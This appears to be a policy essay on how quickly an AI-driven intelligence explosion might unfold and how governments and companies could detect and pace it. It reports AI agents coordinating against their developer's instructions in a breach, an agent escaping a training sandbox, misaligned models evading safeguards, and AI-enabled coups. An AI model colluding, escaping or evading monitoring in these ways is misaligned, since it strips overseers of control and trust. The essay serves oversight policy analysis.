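Researchers who change employers take ideas with them, which has probably helped keep companies' capabilities similar. But this depends on the researchers understanding the ideas. A researcher who had only supervised automated work might know that a new method existed without being able to rebuild it. That knowledge would still be useful to an official, though much less useful to a rival.

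Governments can also end public access suddenly. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched off both models for every customer within hours. A similar order during an intelligence explosion would leave outsiders without a model to test. It would also remove some of the insiders who might have spoken up.

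Companies often boast about their progress, and the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 were more revealing than anything the law required. But outsiders can't easily check statements like Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up.

### How far behind the followers are

A company would find it harder to pull far ahead if rivals could soon reproduce whatever it did. The best evidence of how quickly they could do so comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading ones are Chinese. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) found that it lagged the best closed models by about eight months, while Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models since January was four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a third index, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results for particular skills.

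| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average of leading open models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Same index, models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a general index | 3.4 months |
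| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a well-known public test of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On CAISI's private software test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, and strong models get similarly high scores on the easier ones.

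The gap in months also depends on how scores are converted to time. Epoch AI's average gap was 8 points on its index, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so counting by release dates could make the gap about eight months instead of about four.

Eight months is probably the better guide for automated research, because long, unfamiliar software tasks resemble AI research more than exam questions do. All these figures compare public models. If the leading company has used its best system internally for three months before release, the real gap is closer to a year.

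American rivals are much closer to one another, so no company seems to have a large lead in its public models today. But a lag measured before an explosion can't show how large the lead would become during one, and a lag measured during the explosion could understate the lead. Suppose a company stopped releasing models and doubled its pace of progress, while followers eight months behind continued at the old pace. Eight months later, the followers would match the company's last public model. The measured lag would still be eight months, the time since that model's release, and the best public models would have equal scores. But the company's internal model would be ahead by 16 months of progress at the old pace.

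If followers took longer to match each new release, that would be a warning that they were no longer keeping up. There would also be some reason for suspicion if followers caught up with a leader that had released little recently, because the leader might be keeping a better model to itself. Officials couldn't tell from either sign how good the leader's internal model was, so they would have to ask the company what it was using.

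### Slow adoption

Society could have time to adjust even if a laboratory didn't. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. For example, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials. The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet.

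Kapoor and colleagues still want institutions to change, for example by making drug trials faster, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. If they are right, governments would probably have years to deal with effects such as job losses, even after AI could do the jobs.

An AI company could still adopt AI much faster than a hospital or a bank. Chan and colleagues think AI may well take over AI research before most other work, partly because the research is digital and has many clear measures of success. At Anthropic, the share of research done with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, without the patient consent or regulatory approval that a new medical treatment would need.

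Slow adoption elsewhere could make the loop less visible, since employment and productivity figures might barely change while one company's research advanced rapidly. It would also do little to reduce dangers that don't depend on adoption, such as the theft of a model or an agent escaping the company's control.

Forethought expects the delay outside the laboratory to be fairly short too. Companies may refuse to share the data that AI needs to learn their work, and employees may resist being replaced. But in a competitive industry, one firm's success with AI would put heavy pressure on the others to follow. Forethought guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in such industries within a year of a software explosion.

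Relying on slow adoption would be harder to justify if an AI company let agents start projects and approve the results without waiting for a person, because its own organisation would then no longer set the pace. It would also be harder to justify if employers in many industries signed contracts within months of a new model's release to record and share their work. Outsiders would have a good chance of seeing the contracts, but the change inside the company would probably come first.

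## Would policies triggered by warning signs act in time?

A government that doesn't know whether bottlenecks will slow automated research could wait for evidence before it acts. A disciplined way to do this is an if-then commitment, in which a company or government promises to take a specified action once someone observes a specified capability or risk. For example, a developer might promise to strengthen its security if a model can do an entry-level researcher's job. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that people with very different views of AI progress can support the same commitment, because it requires nothing until a model reaches the threshold. But such commitments rely on accurate tests.

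A looser strategy is to wait for a public event, probably an accident, that alarms politicians enough to act. This avoids arguments about thresholds, but the event may never come, and if it does, nobody will have chosen a response in advance.

### The timing condition

Either strategy works only if

detection lag + decision time + implementation time < time from the first reliable sign to the harm

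The detection lag lasts until someone who can act recognises the warning sign. Decision time is spent debating what the sign means and choosing a response. Implementation time is spent carrying out that response, which could involve anything from hiring inspectors to stopping a training run.

The Hugging Face breach gives a rough idea of how long governments take to respond to a warning. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents took part and coordinated over a makeshift message board, although OpenAI had told them to work separately. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July 2026. The White House Accord came ten weeks later, and minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until the end of January 2027. It isn't clear that the breach prompted the Accord, but if it did, the government will have taken about six months to get from a very clear warning to voluntary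 standards.

A company can move faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

### A timetable for acceleration

Chan and colleagues' model shows how much time there might be to respond. The model starts when AI takes over all AI research. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

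| Doubling | Months it takes | Finished by month | Pace compared with the start | Months left before the ninth is finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1× | 12.7 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.3× | 9.2 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 1.7× | 6.6 |
| 4th | 2.0 | 12.5 | 2.3× | 4.7 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.0× | 3.2 |
| 6th | 1.1 | 15.1 | 3.9× | 2.0 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 5.2× | 1.2 |
| 8th | 0.7 | 16.7 | 6.8× | 0.5 |
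| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 9.0× | 0 |

A report on the first three months would cover two-thirds of a doubling, or about a 1.6-fold improvement in the software, while a report on months 14 to 17 would cover almost four doublings, or nearly a thirteenfold improvement. Officials who based their idea of a normal quarter on the early reports would be badly unprepared for the later one.

Suppose serious harm becomes possible at the ninth doubling, an arbitrary choice because nobody knows how much progress the worst dangers require. A six-month response would then have to begin by month 11, when software was improving a little over twice as fast as at the start. But noise in Epoch AI's public index could hide a doubling of the pace for about five months. With that delay, the first sign would have to appear around month 6, when the pace had risen by only a third. Outsiders would take even longer to notice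 a change that small, so in this case a response based on public benchmarks would come too late.

The model assumes steady returns to research effort, no shortage of chips or data, and research labour that grows in step with software quality. Chan and colleagues caution that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year.

Another assumption is that officials' time to respond starts at full automation, but a useful warning could come earlier. Anthropic's figures on automated research and METR's estimate that the company's pace has about doubled may already count as reliable signs. If they do, officials have had their first warning and may have more time than the table suggests.

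They could also have much less time. In the model, software progress starts at roughly today's pace, so full automation brings no sudden jump. In Forethought's scenario, software would at first improve about eight times as fast. The first doubling would then take 17 days and all nine would take about two months, so the whole explosion could happen between two quarterly reports.

Suppose instead that the loop slows down, so that the first doubling again takes 4.5 months but each later one takes 30% longer than the one before.

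| | Accelerating case | Fading case |
|---|---|---|
| Third doubling finished | 10.5 months | 18 months |
| Ninth doubling finished | 17 months | 12 years |
| Doublings in months 14 to 17 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Third doubling, if research starts eight times as fast | 1.3 months | 2.2 months |
| Ninth doubling, if research starts eight times as fast | 2.1 months | 18 months |

If the harm requires nine doublings and there is no initial jump, a fading loop gives even a slow legislature enough time to act. But if it requires only three and an initial jump makes research eight times as fast, a fading loop leaves hardly more time than an accelerating one. So for dangers only a few doublings away, the size of the initial jump matters more than whether r is above 1.

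### What companies have promised

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards. The 2025 versions of three of these frameworks set the following thresholds for AI research.

| Framework | Earlier trigger | Later trigger | Who decides | Main response |
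|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Each researcher gains as much as from a strong mid-career engineer's help | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security; at the later trigger, a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
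| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model can fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year, observed or projected | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Stronger security and a written case that misalignment risks are acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A model can fully automate any Google AI research team's work at similar cost | Internal governance bodies | Stronger security and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

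Most of these responses protect a model or check its safety, so research could continue at full speed once the company had completed them. OpenAI's halt would do more to slow a feedback loop, but one of its two triggers could come very late. In the accelerating case, research reaches five times its starting speed around month 15. If OpenAI then waited three months to confirm that the pace had lasted, there would be more than six further doublings in that time, and research would be running at over 25 times its starting speed. The other trigger, a superhuman research agent, could apply much earlier if the company tested for it.

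Anthropic's later trigger has a similar problem if the company relies on observed progress. If the model's starting pace counts as normal, software progress over a full year wouldn't reach twice the normal amount until about month 15. The yearly total would still include the slow early months, so by then the current pace would already be more than five times the starting pace. A good projection could give a much earlier warning, but someone would have to act on a forecast that colleagues might dispute.

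Even an early-warning threshold can be hard to apply. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed one by 15 July, but did not publish that view until sixteen weeks later. Companies also write these thresholds, can revise them, and judge whether their own models have reached them, so a company facing competition has some reason to interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour.

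### Ways to shorten the response

An earlier trigger gives the response more time. In the accelerating case, a rule that applied when the pace had risen by about 70% would take effect around month 8, seven months before one that required a fivefold increase. A trigger based on how much research runs without close human supervision could apply before full automation. But AI's share of the work can grow a lot without research speeding up much, so this trigger would produce more false alarms.

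Governments could also authorise actions in advance. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing policies before an explosion and activating them as evidence emerges. They also recommend emergency plans, and war games to practise the decisions. A law might, for example, stop a company from giving more chips to research agents for two weeks after it reached a threshold, unless a named official approved the increase. Officials could argue about the evidence while the restriction was in force. They would still need a way to check how the company used its chips.

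Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much capability can grow per period, which wouldn't require anyone to decide when an explosion had started. If companies could double capability at most once every 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 40 months instead of 17, and a quarterly report would never cover more than two-thirds of a doubling. But officials would need an agreed measure of capability, and companies might save up improvements to use when the limit allowed.

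Fist and colleagues propose "pacing", in which companies would move chips and staff from the riskiest research to safer work and serving customers once automated research crossed a risk threshold. Society would also invest more in its defences. Their example thresholds include a set rate of model improvement, an efficient AI-developed attack on a major encryption system, and one or more misalignment incidents that cause a set amount of harm. CAISI would draw up guidelines with companies and independent experts, including plans to keep AI companies commercially viable during the change.

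This would cost less than switching the chips off, and customers could benefit from the chips in the meantime. But with a plan ready, officials would still need time to decide whether to use it. Crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of the change, and Fist and colleagues don't ask companies or the government to commit to any particular guidelines. Officials could remove much of that delay by making a small, temporary transfer of resources automatic and debating only the larger steps.

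### The dispute over perplexity

Limiting progress requires a way to measure it. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed basing limits on perplexity, which is calculated from pretraining loss. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln(p). The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over a long text, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

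Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

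OpenAI's published figures suggest these questions may be urgent. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

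The change may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord is concerned the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test data is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

A perplexity limit would account for algorithmic progress that a compute threshold misses, because perplexity falls when better algorithms produce a stronger model from the same compute. Developers can also measure perplexity before post-training, so a limit could take effect before anyone had turned the model into a capable research agent.

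Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises three objections. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, companies can alter the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

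| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

These figures strongly support the first objection. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz also finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit of 0.89, set when GPT-4 came out, would have blocked GPT-4.5 but probably allowed both o3 and GPT-5.2.

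Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Progress might slow by less than that, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining might put much more effort into everything else.

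*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of gaming a perplexity limit. A developer could build an extremely capable model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z, which would make its perplexity on ordinary text infinite. An auditor would easily catch this, but subtler versions might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes to a company's training methods.

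Larsen and colleagues worry more that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build better systems despite the limit. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit expired or a company broke it, the company could use all of those methods at once and return to something near the old trend. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better pretraining algorithms.

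They still support the proposal, because it would slow progress somewhat and establish a standard that companies could improve. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, which would suit a software-only explosion better. Perplexity could still give an early warning about pretraining, and the companies already collect the data. But each company measures loss on its own code, so for now outsiders can compare only how quickly each figure falls.

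### The cost of acting too early

A false alarm could delay medical cures, new technologies and economic growth. It would also hurt a company that slowed down while its rivals carried on. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think their companies can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or other outside institutions to restrain everyone. A cautious company could protect itself by promising to slow down only if its rivals do the same, but each company would then have to wait for evidence about the others, which could add months to the response.

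After two or three false alarms, officials would probably demand stronger evidence before acting again, so the next decision would take longer. A pause could also let companies accumulate unused methods or chips and then progress unusually fast when the pause ended. Larsen and colleagues argue that this makes a pause harmful overall only if the later acceleration outweighs the time gained.

How strong the evidence should be depends on the cost of the response. Let p be the chance that a warning is real, q the chance that acting on a real warning prevents the harm, H the size of the harm and C the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile on average if

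p > C / (q × H)

Suppose the threatened harm would be 100 times as great as the harm from a two-week pause, and the pause would prevent it half the time. The pause is then worthwhile if the warning has more than a 2% chance of being real. A response that did twenty times as much harm as the pause, with the same chance of success, would need a probability above 40%. Officials could therefore demand more frequent reports after a weak sign, order a short pause after a stronger one, and save long restrictions for evidence supported by several sources.

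Pausing too soon may also be a mistake. If politicians would tolerate only one three-month pause, it would delay the ninth doubling by three months whether it began in month 2 or month 14, assuming companies didn't save up improvements. A pause in month 14 would let safety researchers study models much closer to the dangerous ones. But by then the government would have only about three months of normal progress left in which to start the pause, so waiting would make sense only if it could stop the work within days.

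Having no plan could do harm even if progress is slow. Fist and colleagues fear that a frightened public would push politicians into crude measures, such as a proposed ban on new AI data centres. Such a ban would hold back useful applications of AI without stopping a company from running a software feedback loop on the chips it already had.

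## How much weight should strategy give to this scenario?

A ban on new data centres could at least slow a feedback loop that needed new hardware. The value of many other policies also depends on how fast AI research accelerates and whether outsiders can see it. Governments have to choose some of these policies before they know either. The table gives rough judgements for four cases, where "fast" means several years of progress within one year.

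| Case | What helps | What does little | What can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and hidden | Inspectors already inside companies; safe channels for staff; powers that officials can use within days | Public benchmarks; yearly audits; laws drafted after the alarm | Threats of sabotage, which give a company more reason to hide |
| Fast and visible | Limits on pace agreed in advance; a deal with rival states; better cyber and biological defences | More reporting, since the acceleration is already public | Publishing research methods, which helps rivals start their own loops |
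| Slow and hidden | Audits; whistleblower protection; rules on how insiders may use internal systems | Emergency pauses, since no sudden change would trigger one | Secrecy rules that keep out auditors as well as spies |
| Slow and visible | Ordinary legislation; reform of institutions | Emergency powers | Long restrictions based on a mistaken forecast |

Preparing only for the slow case is the worse mistake, because if the fast case happens, a government may have no time to correct anything. A government that prepares for the fast case and gets the slow one has wasted some money and created powers that someone might misuse, but it has years to correct this.

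Policy can also change which case occurs. Inspectors and reporting duties make a hidden process more visible, at least to officials. Speed is harder to influence. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests, among other methods, improving algorithms faster now, so that less room for improvement remains when AI takes over the research. Progress might then be slower at its peak, but automation would arrive sooner, which is a bad trade for a government that has barely begun to prepare.

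### How much to do now

Chan and colleagues, who include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, argue for urgent preparation. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, so work begun after an explosion starts would probably finish too late. They want governments to gain visibility into automated research, develop ways to constrain it and help society adapt. Adaptation needs an early start because AI may speed up some threats more than the defences against them. For example, an engineered virus would spread by itself, but people would have to make a vaccine and give it to each patient.

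Forethought would postpone tasks that later AI systems could do in time, such as much of today's manual search for new drugs. Training officials and negotiating treaties are less suitable to postpone because people would still need months or years to do them. Civil servants who handle sensitive work often can't use the best public models, and changing the rules for buying and securing such tools could take longer than the intelligence explosion.

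Fist and colleagues are more selective, and recommend only "low-regret" policies. Such a policy should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap or useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It also shouldn't systematically disadvantage cautious companies or countries, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. More money for CAISI easily meets these criteria because the government needs people who understand AI anyway, but a ban on new data centres doesn't, because it would slow the spread of existing AI.

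This is a good way to choose the first policies, but it leaves out burdensome measures that help only in the fast case, such as a permanent limit on the pace of progress. Fist and colleagues partly deal with this by making "pacing" conditional on a threshold, which has to trigger early enough. Their preference for voluntary disclosure also fits badly with their wish to protect cautious companies, because a company that discloses gives useful information to secretive rivals and gets none back.

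Kapoor and colleagues expect slow adoption to set the pace of change, and would put resilience and institutional reform first. They criticise both executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and critics of the industry whose main remedy is to slow AI down. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they favour many kinds of defence, of which aligning AI systems is only one.

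A big advantage of resilience under uncertainty is that it works even if nobody detects an explosion. A power company that can recover quickly from a cyberattack is safer in all four cases. But resilience is weaker against a company with a far better model that nobody else can use. Early-access schemes already let defenders use new models to find and fix software flaws before attackers get the same abilities, but these schemes work only if the developer tells the defenders the model exists.

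In practice, the three positions overlap. Fist and colleagues also recommend spending on cyber and biological defences, and Kapoor and colleagues want early evidence of recursive self-improvement. The main disagreement is over whether a government should adopt expensive measures, especially limits on the pace of research, before it has strong evidence.

### When an unlikely scenario deserves more effort

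A government shouldn't divide its effort by probability alone, because preparation may achieve much more in one scenario than in another. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario happens. Multiplying that leverage by the scenario's probability gives a rough estimate of the value of preparing for it.

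The numbers in this example are invented. They assume that a government can spend the same budget on any one of three scenarios.

| Scenario | Chance | Risk of disaster without preparation | Risk with preparation | Reduction in overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and visible | 80% | 5% | 4% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Fast and hidden, lasting months | 15% | 40% | 30% | 1.5 percentage points |
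| Over in two weeks, before any preparation is ready | 5% | 60% | 60% | None |

The months-long hidden explosion is less than a fifth as likely as the slow scenario, but preparing for it does almost twice as much good. The two-week explosion is the most dangerous of all and deserves none of this budget, because nothing the government could buy would help. (It might still deserve some research into whether anything could.)

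The result depends heavily on how much preparation achieves. If it reduced the risk in the hidden scenario only from 40% to 36%, the overall reduction would be 0.6 percentage points, and the slow scenario would be the better choice. To break even, preparation would have to cut the risk in the hidden scenario by about 5.3 points. Nobody can measure these effects in advance, so people who already want to work on a frightening scenario can justify it by guessing a larger number.

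Each of the first few inspectors inside a company would probably achieve more than the hundredth. A government should therefore usually split its budget between scenarios, moving money towards the neglected one until extra spending would do equal good in either. At present this favours some basic preparation for the hidden case, such as secure reporting channels and officials who can interpret the reports.

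Forethought used its own guesses to compare futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It expects software to largely drive the 2027 explosion. It estimates that preventing an AI takeover would be worth about 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, because the world would be more likely to avoid other disasters, such as an extreme concentration of power. If the two dates are equally likely, focusing on 2027 is therefore better only if it would cut takeover risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points for every point that focusing on 2035 would cut in that case.

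Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. The estimates are very rough. The two authors' figures for the value of the future differ by a factor of three to five, and they admit that repeating the exercise on another day could change the ranking.

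Delaney similarly suggests in *What timelines to act on* that people should specialise even if they agree on the odds. Staff at AI companies and in key government posts should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. The same reasoning applies to institutions. An agency with technical staff can plan for an explosion that lasts months, while a legislature is better suited to the slow case, provided it gives the agency the powers it needs beforehand.

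### Who would hold power

A software-only explosion would give most power to whoever already owned the chips and the best algorithms. Forethought thinks it would most likely happen in the United States, and that a single company could end up far ahead of everyone else. If progress also required better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have influence, because they control parts of the supply chain. An explosion that required many more chip factories would spread power further, to countries with strong industry or plentiful energy, perhaps including China and the Gulf states.

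The difference comes from how much the leading company depends on other people. A chip supplier can refuse to deliver, and a government can refuse permission for a factory. A company running a software loop on its own chips needs neither of them for a while, and it also needs fewer researchers. Staff who could have slowed a project by resigning would lose much of that influence once AI did their jobs.

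This concentration might be temporary. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that a rapid software explosion would slow after roughly a thousandfold gain, and that growth would then be slower and depend on hardware. The company would need its suppliers again, but by then its leaders might have gained political or military power that they could keep.

Mia Taylor, who co-wrote Forethought's note on timelines, guesses that if the United States gained a decisive advantage from AI, the risk of a coup there would be about 22% with full automation by 2027. Her guess falls to 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045, since slower progress and better preparation would offer some protection. There is no track record to test such numbers against. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that the top companies are now only months apart in capability, which limits what any one of them could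 do. An intelligence explosion could remove that limit.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) proposes checks on both companies and governments. AI companies should enforce rules against misuse, audit their best systems for secret loyalties (hidden training to serve particular people), and share those systems with several outside parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could turn all of them against the state.

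Changing who owns the AI companies wouldn't solve the problem. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that such a dangerous technology can't be left to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view and describes calls for political control as a feature of every technological revolution. Nationalisation would take power from executives, but it could give a president the only superhuman AI in the country. Private ownership would avoid that but leave the executives in charge. Under either arrangement, several institutions would need access to comparable AI and the authority to object.

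Such checks are easier to agree on while nobody knows who will win. Forethought points out that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of everything. Once one had won, it would have little reason to share. Political parties and companies face a similar choice, so agreements to divide power are among the preparations that can't wait.

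### Openness and theft

A software loop would produce many "algorithmic insights", RAND's term for the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. A rival could use these insights without stealing the model itself. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that thieves would also want unreleased models, since waiting for public releases would leave them months behind.

Secrecy also removes people who might notice a mistake. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo expects that by default only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the latest systems were safe. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he feared it would intensify the race, but he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway and China will probably find out about secret projects. He notes that the Soviet Union found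 out about the Manhattan Project, even though it was kept secret from Congress.

Kokotajlo's compromise is for the company to protect its trained models but publish what they can do and why it considers them safe. The company would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. This would bring in far more expertise, though rivals might try to use the access to train their own models on the answers they get.

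Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, are more worried about racing. If a company publicly reported a large shift of compute to internal use, its competitors might feel forced to make the same shift. They add that details of a company's safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to auditors and regulators, with new test results after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

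Kokotajlo probably goes too far in assuming that rivals have little room to accelerate, since they use many chips to serve customers and could move some to research. But their ability to accelerate is mainly a reason to delay or summarise public reports, and doesn't justify keeping officials and auditors uninformed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that companies can publish general information about risks without weakening security. It also warns that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, so someone who sees a problem still needs the power to act.

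### Government access and abuse

Telling "the government" might mean telling only the president and a few advisers. AI Futures Project warns that a company could tell the White House its secret early, so that the president would treat a later whistleblower as a traitor. The White House could then see the evidence, but few people outside it could question its decisions.

Reporting to several bodies that don't share a leader would reduce this danger. It would also give spies more opportunities, so most of those bodies should probably receive only the findings. Chan and colleagues would also give different branches of government AI tools for checking one another. Otherwise the executive could have far better analysis than the court or legislature reviewing its actions. They would also make sure that citizens have timely access to AI that can expose unlawful uses.

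### National speed and international agreement

Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead through tighter chip controls and more electricity. They also want it to use its AI dialogue with China to develop guidelines for rapid progress. Forethought also sees value in a strong lead, because the leading country could slow down at the most dangerous point without being overtaken.

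The two aims can interfere with each other. China might see a growing American lead as a bid for dominance and respond with sabotage or more secrecy. A promise to share the benefits could reassure China if it believed the promise.

A lead would also allow a much shorter pause if both countries had fast feedback loops. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and pauses for three months. If China continues at the old pace, the United States still has a five-month lead when it resumes. If China can improve its models at ten times that pace, it catches up in about 24 days. A country that expects a fast explosion therefore needs an agreement more than a country that expects slow progress, and has less time to negotiate it once the explosion begins.
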